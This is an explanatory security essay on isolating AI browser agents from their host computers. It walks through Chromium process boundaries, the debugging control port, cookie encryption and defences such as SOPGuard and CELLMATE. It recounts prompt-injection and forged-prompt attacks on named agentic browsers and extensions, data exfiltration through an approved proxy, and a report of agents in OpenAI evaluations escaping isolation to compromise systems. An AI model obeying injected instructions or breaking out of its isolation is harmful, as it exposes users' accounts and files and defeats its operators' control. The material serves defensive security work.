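# Isolating AI Agents' Browser Sessions from the Host System

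## The parts of a browser agent and the attackers it may face

A browser agent is software that carries out tasks on websites for a person. At each step, a language model reads the current page and chooses an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a form, and ordinary software performs that action in a browser. The agent needs much of what its user has, especially logged-in accounts, and it often works on the user's own computer. It also reads pages that strangers wrote. Some of those pages contain prompt injections, which are pieces of text that the model follows as if its user had written them.

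Isolation here means separating the browser session from the host. The browser session is the running browser with its pages, cookies, stored data and logged-in accounts. The host is the computer that browser runs on, with its operating system and other programs. Browsers have run strangers' code for decades, so engineers worked out most of the relevant boundaries long before anyone connected a language model to a browser.

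### Processes, kernels and hypervisors

A process is a running program with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls which memory each process can reach, as well as access to the files, the network, the keyboard and the screen. To use any of these, a process has to send a request to the kernel. A sandbox is a set of rules under which the kernel denies most such requests from a particular process.

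A hypervisor runs one layer below the kernel. It runs virtual machines, called guests, and keeps their memory separate. Each guest behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. As a rule, whoever controls one layer controls everything above it. For example, a kernel can read its processes' memory, and a hypervisor can read its guests' memory.

The trusted computing base of a security guarantee is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. If the guarantee is that a page from one website cannot read another website's cookies, the trusted computing base includes the browser, the kernel, the processor and any small program that the developer adds. A mistake in any of them can break the guarantee. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's hypervisors and kernel-level filters proved dependable, while a network proxy written by its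 own engineers failed.

### One action, from request to click

For example, a traveller keeps her documents, a password manager and a few games on an ordinary laptop, and asks an agent to move her flight from Thursday to Friday. The agent needs her airline account and also her mailbox, because the airline has e-mailed her the terms for changes. She has logged in to both in the browser window that the agent uses. The model runs on its provider's servers, and everything else runs on the laptop.

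Her request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software that passes page content to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. The harness runs with the same rights as her other programs. It connects to the browser through the control port, a debugging interface originally meant for web developers.

The browser behind the port consists of several processes. *Process Model and Site Isolation*, part of the documentation for Chromium, the open-source code underlying Google Chrome, describes a privileged browser process and multiple renderer processes. The browser process handles windows, files, cookies and user input. Each renderer process runs the code of web pages inside a low-privilege sandbox. Under site isolation, each renderer process handles only one website, so the airline and the mailbox run in different processes.

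The text of the airline's page starts out in the memory of the airline's renderer process. The harness requests a copy through the control port, either as structured text or as a screenshot. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) found in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* that structured text is the more common method. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a harness that uses structured text. At every step, this harness sends the model the user's instruction, the last action with any error message, the page's address and a list of the visible elements that the agent can click, each with a short identifier such as "a51". To stay within a limit of 26,000 tokens (word fragments), the harness replaces the oldest turns of a long conversation with a short summary of facts.

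By now the page text is in the renderer process, the harness and the provider's servers. Because of the summary, information the agent read in the mailbox can stay in the harness's memory well after the tab has closed.

The model answers with an instruction to click element a51. The instruction is still only text, so the booking has not changed. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) points out that this gap between instruction and action is useful. If the part of the harness that reads pages is separate from the part that clicks and types, developers can put a fixed safety rule in front of the second part, such as one that blocks any click on a payment button.

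If no rule blocks the instruction, the harness turns it into a command and sends it to the port. Chromium's published protocol definition includes one command that sends a mouse event to given coordinates on the page and another that sends a keystroke. The browser delivers the click to the airline's renderer process. The page's code responds much as it would if the traveller had clicked, and initiates a network request that changes the booking.

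That request needs the session token, the secret that proves to the airline that the traveller is logged in. The token is usually stored in a cookie. According to Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, if a website marks a cookie "HttpOnly" so that page scripts cannot read it, the browser is designed to withhold it even from that website's renderer process. The browser's privileged processes attach the cookie when the request is sent. During an ordinary click, such a token is therefore in the memory of those processes, usually also in a file on disk, and finally on the airline's server. The model and the harness never need it. The server accepts the valid token and changes the flight, but the token does not show who clicked.

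However, the control port's protocol has a command that, in the words of Chromium's definition, "returns all browser cookies". According to the documentation of bdg, a command-line tool built on the same protocol, a closely related command includes HttpOnly cookies in its results. The harness, or any other program that connects to the port, can therefore obtain the token with a single command. Chromium's designers recognize a similar risk in the browser's developer tools. Anyone who controlled the developer tools window would obtain the cookies and stored data of every website in the inspected page, so the designers treat that window as trustworthy.

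Passwords raise a related problem, because an agent that logs in by itself has to type them. Mudryi and colleagues describe a technique that first appeared in Browser Use, a popular open-source harness. The harness keeps a dictionary of secrets and gives the model only their names. When the model outputs an action to type one of those names into a field, the harness substitutes the real value just before carrying it out. This keeps the password out of the prompt and off the provider's servers, though the harness still holds it. The substitution can also go wrong, since a model's output varies and may put a name where the secret does not belong.

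Other agents arrange the parts differently. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, sort them by what they can reach:

- An agent that runs as a browser extension works inside the user's everyday browser. It has that browser's open tabs and logged-in sessions, and with the right permissions also local files.
- An agent that starts a clean browser on the user's machine begins without cookies or saved passwords, but the user can log in during the task and local files remain within reach. The flight example is of this type.
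- An agent on a remote computer has neither the user's files nor the user's existing sessions. Some services let the user log in there and keep the session for next time, in which case the token lives on a machine that somebody else operates.

### Two directions of isolation

One purpose of isolation is to protect the host from the agent's browser. SC Media reported that, at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026, researchers from the security company Zenity showed a malicious calendar invitation causing Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, to take over a PC in about five seconds. Perplexity has since fixed the flaw, which depended on Comet's access to local files.

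The problem may extend beyond one product. CTech reported that Zenity also reached local developer tools and internal services through Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Edge, which could give an attacker control of the machine. This does not fit perfectly with SC Media's report that the researchers could not get Chrome with Gemini to interfere with local files. For the traveller, protection in this direction means that the model cannot reach her documents, even if a hostile e-mail in her mailbox leads it to try.

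Isolation in the other direction protects the browser's memory and input from the host. If one of the traveller's games is malicious, it might copy the session token from the browser's files or send its own clicks through the control port. Neither attack requires prompt injection, and even a perfectly behaved model would not prevent them.

An isolation mechanism can protect the host well from the agent but do little to protect the agent from the host. The first version of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, ran inside a virtual machine with its own kernel. Anthropic designed it so that the guest could access only a workspace folder chosen by the user and a settings folder on the host, while credentials stayed in the host's password store. An agent that went wrong could damage the workspace folder but not the rest of the laptop. The same design offers little protection against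 a hostile host, because the host's kernel and hypervisor can read the guest's memory and the credentials are already stored on the host.

Corporate customers complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. This does not mean the virtual machine is protected from its host, because an attacker who controls the host's kernel can do much more than a monitoring program that does not inspect guest memory. Trusted execution environments address that threat by using the processor to block the operating system and hypervisor from accessing protected memory, but they do not help the agent inside resist a hostile e-mail.

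### Why fixed limits, and what they leave open

Developers can try to change what the model does through training, instructions or classifiers that look for attacks. They can also limit the effects of its output through non-learned containment, in which fixed code or hardware enforces the limits whatever the model outputs.

Learned defences have become quite good. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt injections from the testing company Gray Swan, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to the model's responses, the figure was around 5–6%. These are Anthropic's figures for its own model, but even if they are accurate, they explain the interest in fixed limits, because anyone who can send e-mail can make a hundred attempts.

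Human approval is an unreliable last defense. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved roughly 93% of its permission requests. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt, and the agent sent secret keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, there was little for a classifier to flag. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

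*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) generalizes this, arguing that the model should be treated as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a process, with security enforced by the system around it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) develops the comparison in detail, likening the model to an untrusted user, its context to memory, and the harness to the kernel that decides on each request. On this view, telling the model to ignore suspicious text does not enforce security, because only the model applies the instruction and later text can override it. The paper also examines four open-source agents that run on users' own machines. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input, much as if an operating system let programs check their own permissions.

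At Black Hat, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury went further and called "soft" guardrails mostly useless, according to SC Media. That seems too strong, given the benchmark figures above. A defence that stops 999 of 1,000 single attempts is worth having, but it is not enough on its own, because one successful attack may empty a mailbox.

A fixed limit can be simple. To correct an earlier flaw in Comet, Perplexity blocked the agent from opening addresses that begin with "file://", which open files on the user's own computer. The block holds whatever the prompt, but the user can still open these addresses, according to TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked*.

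Fixed limits also fail, first because of faulty code. Mudryi and colleagues found a way to bypass the Browser Use check that was meant to restrict the agent to approved domains. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites a larger case from OpenAI's internal evaluations. In that case, agents used shared infrastructure to get past their isolation, and they compromised systems at OpenAI and at the AI platform Hugging Face.

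The other failure can happen without a bug in the boundary, because a rule that permits an action also permits it for bad purposes. Claude Cowork's proxy allowed traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher put a file with hidden instructions in the workspace, along with a key to an attacker's account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account, and the proxy let them through because the destination was approved. Anthropic says the sandbox "worked perfectly". It then narrowed the rule so that the proxy accepts only requests with the virtual machine's own token.

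Narrower rules help where someone can state in advance which requests to allow. Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops scripts on one website from reading another website's data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, observed that an agent can carry such data across by reading it on one page and typing it into another. The agentic browsers they tested did this frequently, both under attack and in ordinary use. They built a fixed check called SOPGuard, which enforced the policy with a small loss of speed.

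The traveller, however, wants the agent to pass some information from her mailbox to the airline and change her flight. If the model acts on a forged email claiming that the airline recommends Sunday, the agent will make the wrong booking with permitted clicks on a permitted website. Access to the mailbox increases the potential damage, because many services send login codes there. SC Media reported that Zenity's researchers got an agent into accounts with multi-factor authentication by having it wait for the code to arrive. Isolating the browser from the host does not prevent either kind of attack.

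### Seven attackers, in order of power

Calling a browser session isolated means little without specifying the attacker. This section orders attackers by how deep into the machine they reach, not by how common they are, since hostile web pages are far more common than hostile kernels. The order is only approximate among the attackers with the deepest access, because a thief with a locked, encrypted laptop may learn less than someone who controls its kernel remotely.

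1. A malicious page. The attacker controls some of what the agent reads, and perhaps a website's scripts, but stays within the browser's rules. Shapira and colleagues assume an attacker who can post a comment, buy an advertisement or send an e-mail, and who can neither run arbitrary code nor observe the model's reasoning. This modest attacker succeeded in 80–100% of attempts, depending on the harmful action, against agents available in 2025.

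2. A compromised renderer. The attacker has exploited a bug in the browser and now runs native code inside a renderer process. The sandbox still applies. Chromium assumes that such an attacker can forge messages to the browser process, and tries to ensure that other websites' cookies and passwords stay out of reach regardless.

3. Another program of the same user. The malicious game belongs here. It runs outside the browser's sandbox with the traveller's ordinary rights, which often cover the same files that the browser itself uses.

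4. An administrator. This attacker can install software, change system settings and act on the programs of every user. The kernel still checks each request, and some systems refuse certain requests even from administrators.

5. The kernel. The attacker's code now runs in the part that does the checking. It can read the browser's memory, record keystrokes and alter what appears on the screen, unless hardware or a hypervisor prevents it. With a virtual machine there are two kernels, and it matters a good deal which one has fallen. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms around Claude Cowork's virtual machine, of which two lie outside the guest's kernel and would survive an agent that gained full control of the guest.

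6. The hypervisor or cloud operator. This attacker controls the layer beneath the guest's kernel. For an agent on a rented server, that includes the company that owns the server and any employee with sufficient access.

7. Physical access. The attacker has the machine in hand and can attach devices, replace parts or tap the connections between processor and memory, where no software rule applies.

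## Process boundaries inside the browser

Browser engineers designed process boundaries to protect against malicious pages and renderer processes that such pages have taken over. These boundaries work well in an ordinary browser but less well in one that contains an agent, because the agent's job is to carry information across them.

### How Chromium divides the work

A renderer process runs code from whatever website the user visits. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* notes that renderers do not need direct access to the disk, the network or devices, so Chromium can run them in a restrictive sandbox. When a page needs a file or a network connection, its renderer sends a message to a process with more rights. Besides renderers, Chromium has the browser process, a network process, a graphics process and various utility processes, according to *Security for Agents*, its guide for AI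 agents that look for bugs in the browser's code.

The sandbox protects the host from the page, but it does not protect websites from each other. In Chromium's early years, a page shared its renderer process with any frames it embedded from other sites, so an attacker who took over the process could read those frames too.

Site isolation closes that gap with a lock on each renderer process. According to Chromium, the browser assigns the lock before any content loads and never changes it to another site. A "site" usually means the scheme (such as https) plus the registered domain, so two subdomains of the same domain may still share a process.

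The browser process keeps its own record of which site each renderer process is locked to, and checks requests for data against it. If code in the airline's renderer process requests the mailbox's stored data, the browser process refuses, even if the message identifies its sender as the mailbox. Chromium also filters what arrives from the network. A page may load images from other sites, because much of the web depends on this, but the filter is meant to keep other sites' HTML and similar data out of the page's process.

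Chrome adopted site isolation in 2018. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, cites earlier measurements showing that this neutralized 94 bugs from the preceding four years that had let one site access another, but increased memory use by 9–13%.

Site isolation in Chromium varies by platform. Desktop versions isolate all sites. Chrome on Android isolates only some, mainly those where people log in, and only on devices with about 2 GB of memory or more. Chrome on iOS has no site isolation. Neither does Android WebView, the component many apps use to display web pages, so an agent built on WebView would start without this protection.

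### The size of the trusted part

All of this depends on the browser process checking messages correctly, and that process is very large. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, put it at roughly 12 million lines of code, including shared modules such as the password manager.

Zheng and colleagues also sorted 2,233 reports of memory corruption in Chromium and Firefox, disclosed between 2016 and 2025. Memory corruption bugs let an attacker overwrite a program's memory, often as a step towards running their own code. A recurring source of these bugs was the code that receives messages from other processes. This code has to accept input from renderer processes, so an attacker who already controls a renderer can use a mistake there to get into a more privileged process. The researchers list these message receivers among five parts of the browser that have many bugs and too little testing.

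To get from a web page to another site's data in an ordinary desktop browser, an attacker usually needs two bugs, one to take over the renderer process and another to escape it. Requiring two bugs is a reasonable standard for judging agentic browsers.

### Where the agent sits

The traveller's agent has to read both her mailbox and the airline's page. Site isolation is meant to prevent any single renderer process from reading both, so developers give the agent more privileges than a renderer has.

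Lee and colleagues found much the same arrangement in all the products they examined. An agent that runs as an extension has three parts. A content script runs inside each page's renderer process, where it can read and change the page. A background script runs in its own process, holds the agent's logic and communicates with the model provider. The user types instructions into a task panel. The task panel and background script are both on the trusted side. The browser process relays messages between the three parts.

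BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, follows the same pattern by building its agent as an internal extension. Vibe, a smaller open-source browser, gives the task panel its own renderer process and runs the model-related work in the browser process and utility processes.

Running the agent through an extension's background script is a sensible use of process isolation. A hostile page cannot access the script's memory, and Chromium does not let extensions share a process with web pages or with one another. However, the background script receives text from every site the agent visits and can click on any of them. One privileged process can therefore read and act on both an airline site and a mailbox, even though the two sites have separate renderer processes.

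### One compromised renderer, nine vulnerable agents

In work presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Lee and colleagues asked what happens to this arrangement when an attacker controls a single renderer process. They studied BrowserOS, Vibe and seven Chrome extensions, ranging from research-friendly projects such as Nanobrowser to Sider, a page summarizer with six million users. Their attacker owns a website, gets the victim's agent to visit it, and exploits a bug to run native code in the renderer process that displays it, but controls nothing else.

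This assumption is demanding but plausible. The paper counts 295 published Chrome vulnerabilities between January 2023 and December 2025. On average, about six memory-corruption bugs were disclosed each month, and at least one bug every two months allowed an attacker to run code in a renderer process. These are counts of bugs, not successful attacks, and prompt updates remove most of the exposure. The researchers ran their tests on an old version of Chromium with two known bugs.

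All nine products were vulnerable, in one or both of two ways.

Content scripts are allowed to message the background script because page text reaches the agent that way. An attacker in the renderer process can use the same channel to forge a new instruction from the task panel. In eight of the nine products, the background script passed the forged instruction to the model as if the user had typed it. The exception was WebPilot, which only summarizes pages, so an attacker could make it do little.

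The consequences depended on what each agent could do. Nanobrowser, BrowserOS and Eko could click, type and open URLs, so the attacker could operate any site where the user was logged in. In one demonstration, BrowserOS opened a test copy of a conference-submission site, downloaded the user's unpublished paper and sent a summary of its abstract to the attacker's server.

Unlike ordinary prompt injections, forged prompts arrive in the place reserved for the user's own instructions, so the attacker does not have to get the model to obey text from a web page. A model trained to distrust web pages would have no obvious reason to refuse them. In the same study, ordinary injections failed whenever they required several actions in a row, while forged prompts worked even for long sequences.

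**Stolen storage.** Agents keep conversation histories, account details and API keys (the secrets that give access to a paid model service) in the extension's storage. By default, content scripts can read much of this storage through the browser process. The browser process checks that the extension's content script is present in the renderer process making the request, but this check passes because the script is there whenever the agent visits the page. This attack worked on all nine products. Seven exposed an API key and five the conversation history.

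Lee and colleagues attribute the attacks to background scripts that did not verify who had sent a prompt and to products that did not restrict which processes could read the agent's storage. In both cases, developers trusted messages from inside their own extension, although part of that extension runs in the same process as the hostile page.

The paper proposes four defences:

1. Check the origin of each prompt. The browser process labels every message with its sender's origin, using a table that renderer processes cannot alter. The background script should accept prompts only from the task panel.
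2. Restrict access to storage. Content scripts should have to ask the background script for what they need, and it should return only entries on a list of harmless ones, such as the user's colour theme.
3. Expose as little as possible. The list should stay short, and sensitive work should stay in the background script. Sider let content scripts read an API key merely to check whether a model was available.
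4. Preserve the integrity of the user's prompt. The part of the agent that makes plans should not see page content, and a second model should compare each proposed action with the plan and the user's request.

The first three measures provide containment without a learned model and require little code. The fourth combines a fixed restriction, which hides page content from the planner, with a learned one, which uses a second model. In tests with 100 ordinary injections, the success rate against BrowserOS fell from 89% to zero. Hiding page content blocked 85 of the 100 attempts, and the second model blocked the other 15. Nanobrowser's planner already worked without page content, and adding the second model reduced the success rate against it from 52% to zero.

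With the guard model, BrowserOS completed 14% of tasks, down from 20%. The paper calls this decrease of almost a third modest. The researchers adapted their injections to the products' existing defences rather than to the guard model, so the attack success rates of zero may not hold against an attacker who studies it.

The title *Site Isolation is Dead* somewhat overstates the result. The attacker never escaped the renderer process, and the first proposed defence depends on the records that make site isolation work. The failure was in privileged code that ignored information the browser already provided.

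The mistake returned in BrowserOS after its developers received the report. They replaced the background script with a small server on the user's computer that accepts prompts as web requests. Lee and colleagues confirmed that a hostile page could send its own prompts to that server, and the attacker no longer needed a bug in the renderer.

### Crossing between sites without a browser bug

An agent can also undo the separation between sites, even when every process works as designed. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports tests of seven products, conducted at the University of Washington in January and February 2026: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Comet.

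Suppose a hostile page embeds a frame from the user's bank. The same-origin policy prevents the page's scripts from reading the frame, but the agent can see it. When the user asks the agent to summarize the page, hidden text on the page contains instructions to include the frame's contents and enter the summary into a form. If the agent follows them, the form sends the bank details to the attacker.

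The researchers demonstrated the complete attack on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions, so the attack could work there if a prompt injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access to pages, which made them safer but less capable.

The attack in the bank example works only if the bank allows other sites to embed its page and uses fairly permissive cookie settings. But a malicious advertisement in a frame can also steal data from the page around it.

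Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that, for the more powerful agents, the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Browsers used to enforce this policy with fixed code, but for these agents it now depends on a model's judgement. The researchers describe the responses from Brave, Google and Microsoft as thoughtful. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection, but the published study describes a full proof of concept on OpenAI's browser.

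SOPGuard, by Wang and colleagues, tries to make the policy a fixed check again. It labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from, and carries the labels over to any text the agent produces from it. Before the agent writes to a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it stops and asks the user. On the researchers' own benchmark, SOPGuard reduced violations to zero and added 2.07–5.79% to the running time.

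SOPGuard's weak point is that it relies on asking the user. The traveller wants her agent to take details from the mailbox to the airline, so SOPGuard would interrupt her during legitimate work. Claude Code users readily approved its requests, and there is little reason to expect users to be more careful here.

Google has chosen a coarser limit for Chrome. In the company's post *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) writes that Chrome extends site isolation by restricting the agent to origins relevant to its current task. An injection on the airline's page should then be unable to send the agent to the traveller's bank. The post gives no test results. Even if the limit works perfectly, it cannot keep the mailbox and the airline apart, because the traveller's task requires both.

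### One extension commanding another's agent

Browser extensions can also be malicious. Chromium runs each extension in a separate process, but this does not protect an agent that accepts commands from another extension.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, accepted messages from the claude.ai website so the site could start tasks. LayerX, a security company, found that the extension checked whether a message came from claude.ai but not which script on the page had sent it. Other extensions can run scripts on claude.ai, and LayerX built one that declared no special permissions and used it to send Claude arbitrary prompts.

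The researchers used Claude to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send e-mail in the user's name and copy code from a private GitHub repository. Claude required confirmation before sensitive actions, but the attacking script could supply it because the extension did not tie each approval to a particular action. LayerX calls this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of the wrong party.

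LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and that an upcoming release would remove the code that received the messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that code but added approval requests in Claude's side panel, where other extensions cannot click them. LayerX found that an attacker could start a session in the mode that acts without asking, even if the user had chosen to approve actions.

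Anthropic later replaced free-form prompts with nine fixed tasks, so another extension could no longer write its own instructions. However, The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that researchers at Manifold Security could still trigger the nine tasks with a simulated click. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. By default the user has to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it runs immediately.

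Anthropic closed Manifold's report as a duplicate of the earlier problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News inspected version 1.0.80 and found the flaw still present, with no patch as of 14 July. The attack requires the user to have installed a malicious extension that can run on claude.ai. LayerX recommends accepting messages only from named extensions and making each approval valid for one specific action. Both remedies are fixed rules that don't depend on how well Claude recognizes an attack.

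### Rules on requests instead of clicks

Another approach is to assume that an attacker will eventually gain control of the agent, and to limit what it can do with the user's accounts. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does this by checking the HTTP requests that the browser sends to websites.

They chose this layer because clicks are hard to regulate. A click at a given position may open an e-mail on one page and delete it on another. Blocking individual commands does not work well either. When the researchers forbade an agent to open Hacker News directly, it could still find the site through a search engine and click the result. A request to a website's server has a much more stable meaning. On GitLab, a platform for software projects, one specific request adds a new access key to the user's account, regardless of which button triggered it.

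CELLMATE applies its rules in several steps:

1. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", a list that translates requests into named actions such as "view cart" or "place order".
2. The developers or another trusted party write rules for those actions. A rule can allow an action, deny it or attach a condition, such as a maximum price.
3. Before the agent starts, a language model picks the rules that the user's task requires. It sees only the task and the available rules, so text on a web page cannot influence the choice. The user confirms the selection.
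4. A browser extension then checks every request against the selected rules and denies actions that they do not cover. The rules stay fixed until the user changes them.

For the traveller, the rules might allow one change to the booking and forbid cancelling it or editing her account. CELLMATE can limit how often an action happens because, as Meng and colleagues point out, an agent with permission to spend up to $50 could otherwise place two orders of $49 each.

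Fixed code enforces the rules, but a model helps choose them. The three models tested chose the right rules in more than 94% of tasks in each category. On shopping tasks that also required a value such as a price limit, they got both the rules and the value right in 81–97% of cases. One error gave the agent permission to fill a shopping cart when the user had asked for a wishlist.

To test the enforcement, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted harmful actions on GitLab, such as deleting a project or registering an attacker's access key. The scripts simulate an agent that an attacker has fully taken over, which is a harder test than waiting for a model to fall for an injection. CELLMATE blocked all 12 while enforcing rules for reading and commenting on issues. All of the attacks required an action outside those rules, so the result shows that the enforcement works but doesn't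 show that the rules would prevent every misuse.

The delay CELLMATE added grew with the length of the sitemap. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without CELLMATE, 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with 100 sitemap entries, and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with 300. Users might hardly notice the delay, because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model.

CELLMATE's protection has several gaps. If the rules allow comments, the agent can post a harmful one. CELLMATE does not interpret messages sent over WebSockets, the long-lived connections some websites use for live updates. Actions missing from a website's sitemap are unprotected. Websites also have to write and maintain these sitemaps, which may be the largest practical obstacle.

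The guarantee also depends on the browser. Meng and colleagues assume that the browser is trustworthy, that no other extension interferes with requests, and that the agent cannot use developer tools or change settings. If an attacker controls the browser process, these assumptions no longer hold. That process controls the extension's access to network traffic and can read the user's cookies, so the attacker could send a request without submitting it to CELLMATE. A program that copied the session token through the control port could do the same from outside the browser.

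Moving CELLMATE's check into Chromium's own code would remove the risk from other extensions, but the check would still rely on the browser process. A firewall or proxy outside the browser could keep working after the browser was compromised. According to Meng and colleagues, such filters usually make much coarser distinctions, so they may be able to block a network destination but not distinguish a changed booking from a cancelled one.

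## Keeping other programs out of the browser's memory, files and control port

This section covers protecting the browser from the host. A program outside the browser can bypass CELLMATE and the other rules inside the browser if it can copy the session token or send its own commands. The malicious game on the traveller's laptop is such a program. It starts with her ordinary rights but may gain administrator rights later, for example if she clicks "Yes" on an update prompt that requests them.

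### Who may read a process's memory

Desktop operating systems inherited their access rules from shared computers, where the main worry was one person reading another's files. The rules depend mostly on which user is running a program, and much less on which program it is. Daniel Rubery, a Google engineer, wrote in a request for a design review that desktop systems lack application isolation, so local malware can generally access anything the browser can. Phones are stricter; Android, for example, gives each app its own user identity, so one app cannot simply open another's private files.

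To read another process's memory on Windows, a program must request access from the kernel, which checks the request against an access list attached to the target process. By default, this list gives full access to the user who started the process, so a game run by the same user can read the browser's memory. The game can also write to that memory and start code there, which is known as injection.

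Windows also gives each process an integrity level, such as low, medium or high. By default, a process cannot read or write the memory of a process at a higher level. Chromium runs its renderer processes at a lower level than the browser process, so this check helps contain a hostile page. It doesn't protect the browser process from the game, because ordinary programs and the browser process both run at medium.

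An administrator can switch on a debugging privilege that overrides the access list. Even with this privilege, ordinary programs cannot access the memory of protected processes, because the kernel blocks them. Microsoft reserves protected status for specially signed software, such as antivirus services and some parts of Windows, and ordinary browsers do not have it.

Linux applies one permission check to ptrace, the system call that debuggers use, and to the other usual ways of reading a process's memory. In its traditional form, the check passes if both processes belong to the same user and the target has not opted out. Many distributions add a module called Yama, which has four settings:

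- 0 keeps the traditional rule.
- 1 lets a process attach only to its own descendants, or to a process that has named it as its debugger. This is Ubuntu's default.
- 2 requires an administrator's debugging capability.
- 3 forbids attaching altogether until the computer restarts.

Under setting 1, the game cannot read the memory of a browser that the traveller opened from her desktop. But an agent's harness often starts the browser and is therefore its ancestor, so malware that takes over the harness would pass the check.

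macOS comes closest to separating programs from each other. To read or change another process's memory, a program needs that process's "task port", a kernel object unrelated to network ports. The hardened runtime, an option that developers choose when they sign an app, makes the system withhold this object from other programs unless the app's signature explicitly allows debugging. With Apple's System Integrity Protection switched on, an administrator's programs face the same refusal. Apple requires the hardened runtime for notarization, its check on apps distributed outside its own store, so mainstream browsers use it. A Chromium build that a developer compiled at home may not.

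Even on macOS, protecting the browser's memory does not protect its files or control port. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) write that malware on a machine can read the files and memory where browsers keep cookies, and that software alone cannot reliably prevent this on any operating system. They treat all operating systems alike, which seems a little unfair to macOS with regard to memory. Their conclusion still holds, because malware needs only one open route, and it can also trick the user into typing her password.

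### The control port as a front door

A program that connects to the control port does not need to read the browser's memory, because it can use the port's commands to get the cookies, click and type.

Chromium offers two kinds of connection. One is a network port on the computer's loopback address, which is normally reachable only from the same computer. Chrome doesn't require a password. It rejects connections from web pages unless the person who started the browser has allowed them, but an ordinary program can connect without looking like a web page. Programs running under other user accounts can connect too, because all accounts on the computer share the loopback address.

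A pipe is a private channel that the harness creates when it starts the browser, and each of them holds one end. The pipe has no address for the game to connect to. The game would have to take over the harness or copy its end of the pipe, and how hard that is depends on the rules for access between processes. On a default Windows system, this may not be very hard for a program running as the same user. The pipe still removes the easiest route and, unlike the port, keeps out other users' programs. A harness that starts its own browser seldom has a good reason to prefer the port.

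Neither type of connection stops malware from starting its own browser. Until 2025, a program could start Chrome with debugging enabled and point it at the user's everyday profile, and Chrome would decrypt the cookies for the program. *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025) reports that people had discussed this method since 2018 and that its use increased after Google strengthened its protection of cookie files.

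From version 136, Chrome ignores the remote debugging port and pipe switches if they are used with the default data directory, which holds the everyday profile. Google's release notes for businesses say the change covers Windows, Linux and macOS. Debugging still works with a different directory, but Chrome uses a different encryption key for it, so cookie files copied from the default directory can't be read there.

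This protects the traveller's everyday browser, but not a browser that an agent uses with its own data directory, which Chrome still allows. Once the traveller logs in to the airline there, any program that reaches the control port can take over the session. People may also want to move their real data into such a directory. JetBrains' help page *Javascript Debugger* tells programmers who want their usual Chrome settings while debugging to save their preferred user data in a custom directory. Any logged-in accounts in the copied profile are then exposed through a debugging port again.

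For browser automation, Harris recommends Chrome for Testing, a separate version that keeps the old behaviour. That advice suits a developer testing her own site, but it is poor advice for an agent, which reads strangers' pages and needs security updates promptly. According to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, neither Chrome for Testing nor the stripped-down version that runs without a window updates itself, and both are unsafe on any untrusted website. An up-to-date browser with a separate directory and a pipe is a better choice.

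Automation tools can also weaken the protection of stored data. A user's log in *Chromedriver fails to start new Chrome window if Chrome is already open* shows a standard automation program starting Chrome with a debugging port, a temporary profile, a mock keychain and a "basic" password store. The last two settings replace the secure storage of macOS and Linux with simpler substitutes (the log comes from Windows, where they have no effect). They do little harm in a test profile that is soon deleted, but in a profile where an agent stays logged in to a mailbox, they remove protection that the user probably assumes is there.

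Google has continued to restrict such switches. Chrome's team announced in *PSA*, a notice to developers, the removal of two switches that malware commonly used to load unwanted software into the browser, though Chrome for Testing keeps both. SpecterOps' *Return of the Cookie Monster* (2026) reports that an attacker can still get around the restriction on debugging by enabling the debugging interface without the usual switch.

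### App-Bound Encryption

Chrome encrypts the cookies it stores on disk, so the question is who can get the key.

Before 2024, Chrome on Windows encrypted cookies with the Data Protection API, a Windows service that ties encrypted data to a user account. This protected the cookies from other users and from anyone who read the disk of a switched-off computer, but not from other programs the same user ran, such as a game, because Windows would decrypt the data for any of them. Infostealers, malware that collects passwords and cookies in bulk, took advantage of this.

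Google (2024) introduced App-Bound Encryption in Chrome 127 to tie the cookies to the application as well as to the user. CyberArk's *C4 Bomb*, an article about attacking this protection, explains how the design works. In outline:

1. Chrome creates a cookie key, which it uses to encrypt the cookies on disk.
2. It passes the key to an elevation service, a small helper program that was installed with Chrome and runs with system privileges.
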